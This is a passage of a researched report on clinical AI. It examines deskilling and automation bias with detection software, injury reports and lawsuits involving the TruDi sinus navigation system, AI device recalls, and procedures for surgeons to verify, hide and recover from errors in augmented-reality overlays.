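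A habit like that could persist when the software is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and from then on used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI during roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

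The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that AI erodes skill, although many readers took this one as proof. The study had no group of doctors working without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed in that time could explain the result. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who for this reason warned against blaming AI alone.

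Patient mix does not seem to explain the lower detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Workload is harder to rule out. The study included 795 examinations from before the software arrived and 1,382 from afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it), even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. The two periods were roughly the same length. If the same doctors were doing far more examinations, they may have been more tired or hurried. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so any drop in detection seems to have been mainly among less dangerous growths.

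Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a lapse of judgement in the moment, from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other things. Doctors with 27 years of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, but they could get used to searching less thoroughly and would then find fewer adenomas when the software is off.

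Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs rigorous trials. There is also some evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls Okumura and colleagues' study of the same kind of software a reassuring signal. Budzyń and colleagues also raised a problem that affects trials of overlays. If doctors in a trial switch between working with and without AI, and using it makes their unaided work worse, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of AI.

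Trainees face a different risk, because they may never learn to work without the software, or may learn its mistakes. Vicente et al. (2025) had 86 medical students classify simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some had help from a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of sample and accurate on the rest. Those students made more errors on that type than students without help, and continued to do so after the AI was removed. Similarly, a trainee who learns anatomy from an overlay that always shows a nerve ending too early could make the same mistake when operating without it. Unlike the students in this study, though, surgical trainees also have textbooks, dissection and a senior surgeon to correct them.

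### When surgeons ignore a correct warning

Distrust also causes harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it, although this depends heavily on context.

In the aneurysm survey, the software labelled 87% of the frames correctly, but the people using it averaged 78%, so as a group they would have done better by copying it. Williams and colleagues state that people with AI outperformed either people or AI alone. That holds for the neurosurgeons, who scored 88% (92% among the senior ones), but the anaesthetists (77%) and nurses (70%) scored well below the software.

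Ignoring a warning can be reasonable if most warnings are false, and most can be false even when the software is accurate. Suppose a system checks whether the instrument is close to a critical structure, and it is close in 5% of checks. The system warns in 90% of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). In 1,000 checks, it gives 45 true warnings in the 50 dangerous cases and 95 false warnings in the 950 safe ones, so only 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32%, are true.

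A surgeon who works with this system will learn that most of its warnings are false alarms. She will also learn to trust it when it gives no warning, because 855 of the 860 checks without a warning are safe. Her experience supports both lessons, but relying on them is dangerous. If she starts dismissing warnings without looking, she will miss the 45 that are true, and if she stops checking for herself when there is no warning, she can run into the 5 dangers the system misses.

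Making the software more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught all 50 dangerous moments, only 50 of 145 warnings would be true. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false warnings to about 10, and more than 80% of the remaining warnings would be true. Restricting the warnings to riskier parts of the operation would also help. If 20% of the checks were at dangerous moments, the original system would give 180 true warnings and 80 false ones, so 69% would be true. But someone would have to decide in advance which parts are risky, and the system would give no protection elsewhere.

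Some distrust is also well founded. In the first operations with the London pituitary system, Khan and colleagues recorded a median trust score of 4.3 out of 7, and the theatre team criticised its marks on the carotid arteries. A higher score would have been more worrying, because the software had missed most of the arteries in testing.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Experiments give little support to the claim in *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, that a heatmap or a set of similar cases lets a surgeon judge the logic behind a system's recommendation of a different cutting plane. In one experiment, reported by DOTmed, physicians received diagnostic advice with either a "local" explanation, which points to features of the image in front of them, or a "global" one about how the system works in general. The local explanations made good advice more convincing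 but did not protect physicians from bad advice. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time.

More recent work suggests the same. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids by how much more often people followed the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. Written explanations made no significant difference, and visual ones helped only slightly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment in which researchers introduced plausible errors by shifting 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. They tested the advice with and without heatmaps. According to its headline, AI can make the error "more persuasive". Only six radiologists took part, so the result needs repeating.

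An explanation may help even less with an overlay, because the green line already shows where the software places the nerve, and a heatmap over the same strand would largely repeat that. Surgeons may still like having the explanation. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* asked surgeons which explanations they preferred, and acknowledges that some may have been satisfied with one they had misunderstood.

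**Confidence displays** have done somewhat better. In *Engaging with AI*, showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. This can work only if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but it can give high confidence scores on unfamiliar anatomy. A probability shown to two decimal places can also look more certain than the data justify, according to the review of cardiac surgery and training.

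*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. If people reject too much good advice, overstating the AI's confidence can raise their average accuracy. But it also takes away the surgeon's cue to doubt the occasional mark that is badly wrong, so a better average does not justify it in surgery.

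**Committing to a judgement first** has the best support, though most of it is indirect. The most effective aid in *Engaging with AI* was a set of reflective questions from the AI, which significantly improved people's ability to tell good suggestions from bad. Answering questions about a suggestion differs from deciding before seeing it, but both make people think before they accept it. The *International AI Safety Report* also discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a possible way to reduce automation bias.

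Committing to a judgment before seeing the software's does not fully protect people from its errors. Participants in the 2024 pituitary study drew their own outlines first, and some still made them worse to match the software. In surgery, committing first would suit a natural pause. Before clipping the duct to the gallbladder, the surgeon could say which structure she believes it is and only then turn on the overlay. If the overlay labels it differently, she has a specific reason to look again. During continuous dissection, she makes small decisions every few seconds, so doing this would constantly interrupt her.

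General training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep physicians from following its mistakes. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free suggestions. The newsletter reports a 14-point reduction, which may be an adjusted figure, because the two averages differ by 11.6 points.

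Practice with the errors a particular system makes might work better. The *International AI Safety Report* says that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, and recommends helping them form accurate expectations. Dratsch's team used this effect to build trust by making the first ten suggestions correct. Surgeons could instead learn to use an overlay on recorded operations, where mistakes harm nobody, and see false and missing marks from the start. No trial has yet shown that this makes surgeons better at catching errors in the operating room.

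Doctors who know how the software fails can still lose their unaided skill. To prevent this, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees. If the fall in the Polish study came from careless searching when the AI was off, switching it off more often might not be enough, and doctors would also need to see their unaided results.

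## What harm has been reported from systems in use?

The fullest public account of injuries to patients concerns TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports of problems with TruDi before its maker added AI in 2021 and at least 100 afterwards, according to Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026). Two patients had strokes and sued. Nobody has publicly established that the AI caused any of the injuries. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave the wrong position for an instrument. It calculates that position from a magnetic sensor and an earlier scan and does not interpret live video.

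### What TruDi does and what the AI added

Surgeons use TruDi in operations for chronic sinusitis, a lasting inflammation of the sinuses. In a sinuplasty, one of these operations, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus's opening so that the sinus drains better. The eyes, brain and carotid arteries are close by, often behind thin bone, so the surgeon needs to know exactly where the instrument's tip is.

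TruDi went on sale in the United States in April 2018, The Hearing Review reported. The FDA cleared the second version in January 2020, and Innolitics has republished the clearance summary. A pad creates a magnetic field around the patient's head, and the field induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software uses that current to calculate the tip's position. The surgeon uses a probe to register a CT or MRI scan to the patient, and a tracker on the forehead compensates for head movement. An icon on the scan shows where the tip is.

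The system is specified to have a root-mean-square error of no more than 2 mm, and in a simulated operation its average error was 1.1 mm. But if a system only just met the specification, and its errors were random, normally distributed and equally spread in every direction, about 39% of readings would be off by more than 2 mm and 8% by more than 3 mm. Errors that large could matter near an artery, even when the system is working as specified.

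Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced TruDi's two AI features on 30 September 2021, and Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* describes both. TruSeg automatically labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan made before surgery, so that TruDi can alert the surgeon when a tracked instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest valid path that does not cross bone. The instrument's position is the only live input to the "real-time feedback" the company promised. As described, neither feature analyses the endoscope image or calculates where the instrument's tip is.

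A labelling error could still hurt someone, for instance if the system gave no warning as an instrument neared an unlabelled structure. An error in the instrument's tip position could also cause harm, even if every label were correct, because the software would measure the distance from the wrong place.

### Eight reports, then a hundred

Seven of the eight early reports described malfunctions, and one described an injury. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injury to a major artery.

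Averaged over the time TruDi had been on sale, reports rose from roughly two a year before the AI was added to about 24 a year afterwards. Reuters gives no count of operations. If, for example, surgeons had used TruDi 2,000 times a year before the AI and 20,000 times a year afterwards, the rate would have been about one report per thousand operations in both periods. If use had stayed level, the rate would have risen about tenfold. The reports alone cannot show how much the rate changed, but sales or usage records could narrow it down.

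Even a real rise in the rate would not show what caused it. A new version of the software can change many things besides the AI, and surgeons may have started using TruDi for harder operations or with new instruments. People are also more likely to report a problem after hearing of similar ones.

The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that it redacts them to protect trade secrets, and that they cannot establish fault on their own. It sometimes receives several reports about one incident, so there may be fewer incidents than reports. Incidents can also go unreported, because someone has to suspect the device first. A surgeon who injures an artery while relying on a false position from the device may blame the injury on difficult anatomy.

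Johnson & Johnson referred Reuters' questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024. Integra replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when an adverse event happened. It also said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. Integra is right that the reports do not prove causation. But most of the injury reports allege a particular fault, that the display showed a wrong position, so Integra's first statement understates what they contain.

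### Two strokes in Texas

Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty at a hospital in Fort Worth in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and a stroke. Surgeons removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain, according to her supporters' fundraising page. More than a year later, she said she still found it hard to walk without a brace.

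Dean also performed this kind of operation on Donna Fernihough on 19 May 2023, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Donna Fernihough*. According to her lawsuit, a carotid artery "blew" and blood sprayed as far as an Acclarent representative who was watching. She had a stroke that day.

Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as "a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order kept the supporting documents from its reporters. The 80% goal is hard to interpret without knowing what the company was measuring. An 80% overlap between automatic and expert outlines of a sinus might be respectable, but showing the instrument in the right place in only 80% of operations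 would be very poor.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. The 2020 clearance summary lists Biosense Webster of Israel as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Whether that affects liability is a legal question. Both suits were still open when Reuters published its report, and no later ruling on what caused the strokes appears to have been reported.

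An earlier ruling in Ralph's case shows how little a patient may be able to find out. Bishop reports in *AI Litigation Update* that in August 2023 Ralph asked a Texas court for evidence before deciding whether to sue the company. She named three possible causes: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, and a defect in the device, particularly its AI. Her lawyer said that the monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working properly, and that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

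The trial court ordered Acclarent to give testimony and hand over documents. An appeals court reversed that order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline for suing Acclarent. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) held that she had not shown why she needed the testimony before suing, or why its benefit outweighed the burden on the company. The court did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

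The lawyer's remark about Dean's records fits several explanations. The display may have put the tip in the wrong place, or shown it correctly without warning that the artery was near. The display may also have been right, and Dean misread it or was not looking at it. Because he performed both operations, the two strokes are not enough to distinguish problems with the device from problems with how he used it.

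According to federal records, Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. Any finding about the strokes would depend heavily on his evidence, and he has that financial tie and a personal stake in the finding. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Integra said Dean is no longer a TruDi consultant.

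### How to tell which part failed

One well-documented fault shows that a problem with the AI version of TruDi is not necessarily a problem with its AI. In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using a particular curette, a scraping instrument, with TruDi until they had installed new software, because the system displayed the curette's tip in the wrong position. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the number of affected units as 141 and the cause as "Software Design Change", and lists fluid leaks, damage to vision and damage to the base of the skull as possible harms.

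The recall notice does not mention AI, and the fault may not have involved the machine-learning model, since a programmer can break the calculation of an instrument tip's position while changing something unrelated. The recall does not explain the two strokes, because it concerned a curette and both patients had balloon procedures. But it makes the allegations of wrong positions more believable, because it confirms that one version of the software could show an instrument in the wrong place.

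To blame the algorithm for an injury like Ralph's, an investigator would first have to establish where the instrument really was, perhaps from a scan showing where the artery was damaged, and then compare that with the position displayed at the same moment. If the two positions differ, the fault is somewhere in the process of locating the instrument's tip. The registration may have been poor, the forehead tracker may have slipped, metal may have distorted the magnetic field, or the software may have stored the wrong shape for the instrument. Running the same sensor readings through the versions of the software from before and after the AI update would show whether the update introduced the error.

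If the position was right, the investigator would next check the labels. Specialists could outline the artery on the patient's scan and compare their outline with TruSeg's, if TruSeg had labelled the artery at all. The investigator would also need to know whether the alerts were on, whether one sounded, and whether the surgeon was following a path drawn by TruPath. A wrong label would implicate the algorithm only if a correct one would probably have changed what the surgeon did. If all of these outputs were correct, the more likely causes are the balloon, unusual anatomy or the surgeon's own decision.

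More than one of these errors can occur at once. If the overlay shows the tip 2 mm from its real position and the artery's outline 2 mm too narrow, either error alone might not matter, but together they could make a warning come 4 mm too late.

All of this depends on what the system saved. According to a later summary on Innolitics, TruDi's second version did not support archiving patient data, and the third, cleared on 21 July 2023, added this feature. Both strokes happened before that date, so the system may never have saved some of the evidence, although it may have kept other logs.

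The clearance documents do not provide the missing information. The FDA cleared both versions without data from patients. The summary for the third version lists four kinds of test, none specifically about how accurately the software labels anatomy. The recall notice places the faulty 2023 software under the January 2020 clearance, which predates the AI features by 20 months, but the FDA may still have reviewed the AI separately. At a hearing in Ralph's case, Acclarent's lawyer offered a sworn statement on whether the agency had approved the AI, but the appeals court's opinion does not include the answer.

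### Reports and recalls of other AI devices

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 devices that use AI. At least 115 of the reports (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. This percentage is a poor estimate of how often AI is at fault, because the total includes faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable, and a hospital that sees only a wrong result may not know that an algorithm produced it.

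There have been at least 16 reports that heart monitors made by Medtronic failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, and said that none had harmed a patient. The company may well be right, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

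Recalls are stronger evidence than reports because a company has to acknowledge a problem. An August 2025 letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules, according to Reuters. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* quotes the researchers' concern that the FDA's process "may overlook early performance failures of AI technologies".

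That explanation may be right, but the age of the devices could also account for part of the early peak in recalls. About half of the AI devices now on the FDA's list were added after 2022. If a device was authorised 18 months before a study ends, the study covers its whole first year but only six months after that. A group of recently authorised devices will therefore show a high share of early recalls even if the risk of recall never changes, so the comparison is fair only with devices of similar age.

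The figures are also of little use for judging surgery. Neither Reuters nor The Week gives the number of recalls that involved surgical devices, and a recall can concern a fault that never reached a patient or had nothing to do with the AI. The curette recall, for example, may have been unrelated to the AI.

The FDA may also have become less able to spot such failures. Current and former agency scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in its main unit for assessing these devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Two former employees said that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

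### Position errors and live interpretation

None of the events in the Reuters investigation involved an AR headset or software that, like Eureka, colours live video of an operation.

| Event | What was allegedly wrong | Kind of output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most TruDi injury reports | Location of an instrument | Navigation position | Unverified |
| Strokes of Ralph and Fernihough | Guidance near a carotid artery | Navigation position, with AI features based on an earlier scan | Alleged in lawsuits, denied by Acclarent |
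| TruDi curette recall | Location of the curette's tip | Navigation position | Fault acknowledged, put down to a software design change |
| Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program | Names of fetal body parts | Interpretation of an image, outside surgery | One report, with no stated harm. The owner says it indicates no safety issue. |
| Medtronic heart monitors | Missed abnormal rhythms | Interpretation of a heart signal, outside surgery | 16 reports. Medtronic accepts one miss. |

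Sonio Detect is the closest of these to an overlay that names tissue. The 2025 report about it claims that the program mislabeled fetal structures.

The lack of reports about live interpretation is weak evidence that it is safe. Few hospitals use it, and its errors are harder to recognise as device failures. If TruDi's icon appears inside the brain while the instrument is resting on bone, the surgeon can see that something is wrong. But if an overlay fails to colour a nerve and the surgeon cuts it, she will probably record a nerve injury, which is a known complication of many operations, and may never think to report the software.

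## How does the surgeon keep control and take over when the system fails?

To stay in control, a surgeon has to catch an overlay's errors before she acts on them. She can do this if she knows what the system can recognise, has independent evidence to compare with its marks, has time to compare them, can hide the marks at once, and is under no pressure to follow them. These five conditions come from reasoning about how overlays fail, not from trials, but a hospital can check each of them.

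### Checking the five conditions

The simplest way to test the surgeon's knowledge is to ask her before the operation which structures the installed version marks and what an uncoloured area means. The answers can change with an update, as they did when Eureka began to mark nerves, so what she learned in training may be out of date. With a registered model, she also needs to know its usual error. *The Role of Augmented Reality Neuronavigation in Transsphenoidal Surgery*, a review of pituitary surgery through the nose, gives 2 mm as the generally accepted limit for target registration error and cites an analysis in which conventional navigation systems did not consistently achieve an acceptable error. A surgeon who knows this will slow down when an outlined artery is 3 mm away, and will not cut along the edge of the outline.

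A check on an AR mark is independent only if the fault that misplaced the mark could not also have affected the check. *Augmented-reality-assisted minimally invasive quad-rod spinopelvic fixation for spinopelvic dissociation* describes a spinal operation in which the surgeons wore AR headsets and used conventional navigation views as an extra check. Those views could reveal that a headset had slipped. But if both displays used the same registration, as seems likely, a registration error would have shifted both by the same amount. The surgeons also checked against anatomical landmarks, which do not depend on the registration.

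Suppose an overlay and the method the surgeon compares it with are each wrong in 5% of checks. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.25% of checks (0.05 × 0.05). If their errors always have the same cause, both are wrong in 5% of checks, and the comparison adds nothing.

Surgeons usually have time to check the marks, but the schedule has to allow for it. Twelve checks of 30 seconds each take six minutes, which is little in a three-hour liver operation but about a sixth of a 38-minute hernia repair. During heavy bleeding, the surgeon may have no time to check, so she should not rely on the marks then.

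An off switch is useful only if the surgeon can operate it with sterile gloves on and an instrument in each hand. A button on a workstation across the room is not enough unless a named colleague stands next to it. A pedal, like the one in the London pituitary trial, may work. The team can test the setup by timing how long it takes to get from "overlay off" to a plain picture. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* suggests restricting voice commands to privileged users to avoid accidental activation. This makes sense for commands that move a robot, but anyone in the room should be able to hide a mark, because hiding one by accident does little harm.

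Pressure to comply is the hardest condition to check. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, reports a concern that hospitals will standardise the use of autonomous surgical systems and put patient throughput ahead of surgeons' judgement. Overlays could create subtler pressure. If a surgeon has to explain why she overrode a mark but never why she followed one, following is easier. A log of overrides could add to the pressure if managers use it to rank surgeons. A hospital can check whether it asks for reasons in both cases. It can also make clear that a company representative in the room may help with faults but has no say in whether to keep using the system.

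### One operation, step by step

Suppose a surgeon is removing a small liver tumour and the nearby gallbladder through keyhole incisions. Her screen can show a model of the tumour aligned with the live picture, and other software can colour the bile ducts in that picture. Nobody seems to have tested a complete routine for using such overlays, and the steps below have different kinds of support.

| Step | What supports it |
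|---|---|
| Briefing before the incision | Expert opinion and FDA advice |
| Checking alignment on a landmark | FDA advice, and a large series of brain operations in which such checks found errors |
| Agreeing when to show the overlay | Surgeons' stated preferences |
| Pausing before an irreversible step | A before-and-after study of gallbladder surgery without overlays |
| Confirming by another method | Surgical practice, but no trial of it as a safeguard against wrong overlays |
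| Checking again after movement | FDA advice and the known causes of drift |
| Rules for switching off and back on | Expert opinion, partly borrowed from other safety routines |

Before the incision, the team confirms that the scan belongs to this patient and checks how old it is. The surgeon says what the software marks and what might confuse it, such as scars from an earlier operation. Someone tries the off switch and checks that the ultrasound machine works. All this can fit into the "time-out" that surgical teams already hold to confirm the patient, site, procedure and equipment.

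The surgeon checks the alignment by touching a recognisable landmark with a tracked instrument and comparing the instrument's real position with the displayed one. In a 2017 safety communication, reproduced in MedWrench's *Class 1 Recall* (2017), the FDA recommended that surgeons using navigation systems do this throughout the operation. The landmark should be one that the registration did not use, because the model can fit the registration data closely and still be in the wrong position. One landmark is not enough, because the model can match there and still be rotated around it.

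Bopp, Corr and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies*, show how often such checks find a problem. They studied 293 consecutive patients from whom one surgeon removed brain lesions, using a microscope that displayed outlines over the tissue. Registration was very good, with a mean target error of 0.84 mm. Yet the overlay did not match the blood vessels on the surface of the brain in 43 of the 242 operations where the team compared them (18%), and the average correction was 3.0 mm. Bone landmarks were out of line in only 2 of 85 operations. The brain can shift once the surgeon opens the skull but bone does not, which may explain much of the difference.

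Those figures are a good reason to check soft tissue as well as bone, but they do not show that the checks prevented injuries. The team judged the match by eye and may have missed some errors. They could correct the overlay only within the microscope's plane of focus, so any error in depth remained. Bopp and colleagues therefore say the user must verify the corrected registration with a pointer.

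**The team also agrees when to show the overlay.** The surgeon might use it to plan the cut around the tumour, hide it while she dissects, and bring it back at agreed decision points. Surgeons tend to prefer seeing the overlay on request, but showing it at fixed points also covers dangers they do not suspect.

**Before an irreversible step**, such as clipping the duct to the gallbladder, she pauses. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review, recommends a pause at four moments in gallbladder surgery:

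- on entering the abdomen
- before dissecting the area around the duct and artery
- whenever the anatomy is uncertain
- before clipping and dividing the duct and artery

The camera holder pulls back for a wide view, and the surgeon orients herself by fixed landmarks, including the bile duct, the hepatic artery and the nearby bowel. If she were using an overlay, she would keep it hidden until she had committed to her own judgment of where she was.

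The evidence for the pause is stronger than for most of the routine. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* describes a study by Mascagni and colleagues of a "5-second rule", which required surgeons to stop and assess whether they had achieved the critical view of safety. After the rule took effect, the quality of the view improved and more surgeons chose a bailout, a safer alternative to finishing the operation as planned. Other changes over the same period could explain some of this, and a better view may not mean fewer injuries, but the pause takes only five seconds.

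**The surgeon then confirms the mark by another method.** The best one depends on what she needs to know:

- Direct view works for an exposed duct but not for a tumour 3 cm deep.
- Touch can reveal a firm tumour in open surgery, but long keyhole instruments convey much less.
- Ultrasound shows the tumour and large vessels where they lie now. It is independent of the registration only if she reads the ultrasound picture itself, and not a copy that the navigation system has placed on the scan.
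- A fluorescent dye that the liver excretes into bile makes the ducts glow under near-infrared light. Thick or inflamed tissue can hide the glow, so a dark area does not prove that no duct is there.

*Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality*, a study of epilepsy surgery, describes a similar combination, in which the team could check the overlay with a pointer, surface vessels and ultrasound before removing tissue. If the methods disagree, the surgeon should not average the positions they give. For example, if ultrasound shows a tumour 8 mm to the left of its outline in the overlay, the tumour is unlikely to be 4 mm to the left.

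**Drift can begin at any time after a successful check.** The FDA warns that a navigation system cannot immediately detect when the patient reference has moved relative to the anatomy. If the team checked only every 20 minutes, a shift at a random moment would go unnoticed for 10 minutes on average. It is better to check after anything likely to cause a shift, such as tilting the table, changing the gas pressure, freeing the liver from its attachments or knocking the reference marker.

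Viewing the overlay from another angle can also expose an error. *The value of Augmented Reality in surgery*, a usability study of keyhole liver surgery, found that an overlay could be visibly misaligned from some camera positions even when nothing in the scene changed shape. The surgeon should use a surface landmark for this test, because even a correct mark for a buried tumour appears to shift across the surface as the viewing angle changes.

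### Blank screens and plausible marks

If the screen goes blank, everyone knows the system has failed. When the marks are on a second monitor, the surgeon still has her main picture and can continue or pause. When they are on the main picture and its video runs through the overlay's computer, she may lose sight of the operation and have to hold still until the plain picture returns.

A plausible mark in the wrong place is more dangerous than an obvious failure because nothing prompts the surgeon to stop. According to the FDA's recall record, the graphic that showed the needle's depth in Medtronic's brain biopsy software could fall out of sync with the rest of the screen and show the needle in the wrong position. The rest of the display gave no sign of failure. Medtronic (2021) told users to compare the graphic with the distance to the target and the crosshairs, and to use a mechanical stop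 on the needle. The stop is the stronger safeguard because it limits the needle's depth even if the screen is wrong.

A later notice, Medtronic (2023), described a depth graphic that was inaccurate with certain scans, and advised surgeons to ignore it but keep using the other navigation information. Using the rest of the system is reasonable when the manufacturer has identified the faulty part. But during an operation, a surgeon who sees two conflicting readings usually cannot tell which is wrong, so she should trust neither until she has checked them against the patient.

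In other cases nothing on the screen looks inconsistent, and the surgeon can detect the fault only by comparing the display with the patient's anatomy. AORN's *FDA Recalls Brainlab's Cranial Image-Guided Surgery System* reports that the system was recalled, in the FDA's most serious recall class, because the displayed position could differ from the patient's anatomy.

### Lessons from cars and surgical robots

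Research on automated driving has tested silent failure directly. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. In another study, drivers detected 49% of hazards when they had six seconds to take over and 29% when they had three.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested AR displays in a driving simulator with 48 drivers. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, and got no alarm. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects that the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was a clue that something was wrong. Others saw the car's planned path, both displays, or neither.

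Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%. The type of display did not by itself significantly affect whether they took over. Boxes alone raised drivers' reported awareness of the situation by 0.6 points on a scale that went up to 7. The planned path, with or without boxes, raised trust but did not significantly raise awareness. The drivers had practised on a silent failure beforehand, so drivers who were not expecting one might do worse.

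If surgeons respond the same way, adding a recommended cutting line to labelled anatomy could make them trust the display more without helping them notice more. This is only an inference, since the study included no surgeons.

The comparison with cars is also limited because an overlay doesn't move the instruments. They stop when the surgeon stops, so she can usually take a minute to think unless the patient is bleeding, whereas a car keeps moving while the driver works out what is wrong. A failure is therefore easier to respond to in surgery, but it may be harder to notice. A driver can see the car leave its lane, while a surgeon following a displaced line may see and feel nothing unusual. She may have made several cuts by the time she notices, so she has to review past decisions as well as take over future ones.

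Surgical robots raise the question of who should start the handover. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) distinguishes direct control by the surgeon; shared control, in which the surgeon and robot both contribute to a movement; and supervised autonomy, in which the robot does some tasks while the surgeon oversees it. A surgeon using an overlay has direct control throughout. When the overlay fails, she takes back the part of the judgement she had left to the software.

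*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes two approaches for robots that act on their own. Either a person watches and decides when to intervene, or the robot signals for help. Constant watching is a heavy burden, and the person has to predict what the robot will do next. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) takes the second approach, with a system that uses a group of models to estimate how uncertain a prediction is and returns control to the surgeon when the situation looks unfamiliar.

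An overlay could likewise remove its marks when the picture differs too much from its training videos. It would need to display "not assessed" instead of just removing the colour. This check would miss errors the system makes with high confidence, so the team would still need its own criteria for switching the overlay off.

*Evolving surgical teams* predicts that surgeons will gradually delegate narrow tasks to robots and choose which steps to keep based on their experience and the difficulty of the case. Hospitals could introduce overlays in the same way. Surgeons might at first treat marks only as prompts to look more closely, and use them to decide where to cut only after they have proved accurate in that hospital's patients.

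### Switching off and back on

A team that agrees on its triggers beforehand does not have to argue about them during the operation.

| What someone notices | What the team does | Before the marks return |
|---|---|---|
| A mark is off its landmark by more than the agreed limit | Hides the model | Correct the registration, then check two landmarks not used for the correction |
| The reference marker, table or organ has moved | Hides the model until the surgeon has checked it | Repeat the landmark check |
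| Marks trail, freeze or disappear | Hides them and checks that the plain picture is live | See that the marks follow movement and still match a landmark |
| Blood or smoke obscures the tissue | Treats the whole picture as unassessed | Clear the view and test the labels on a structure the surgeon can identify |
| The anatomy looks unlike anything the software was built for | Hides the labels | Usually leave them off |
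| Another method contradicts the overlay | Stops before cutting and hides the marks | Explain the disagreement |

The limit in the first row depends on the operation. An error of 3 mm may be tolerable when the planned margin around a tumour is 10 mm, but not when an artery is 3 mm away.

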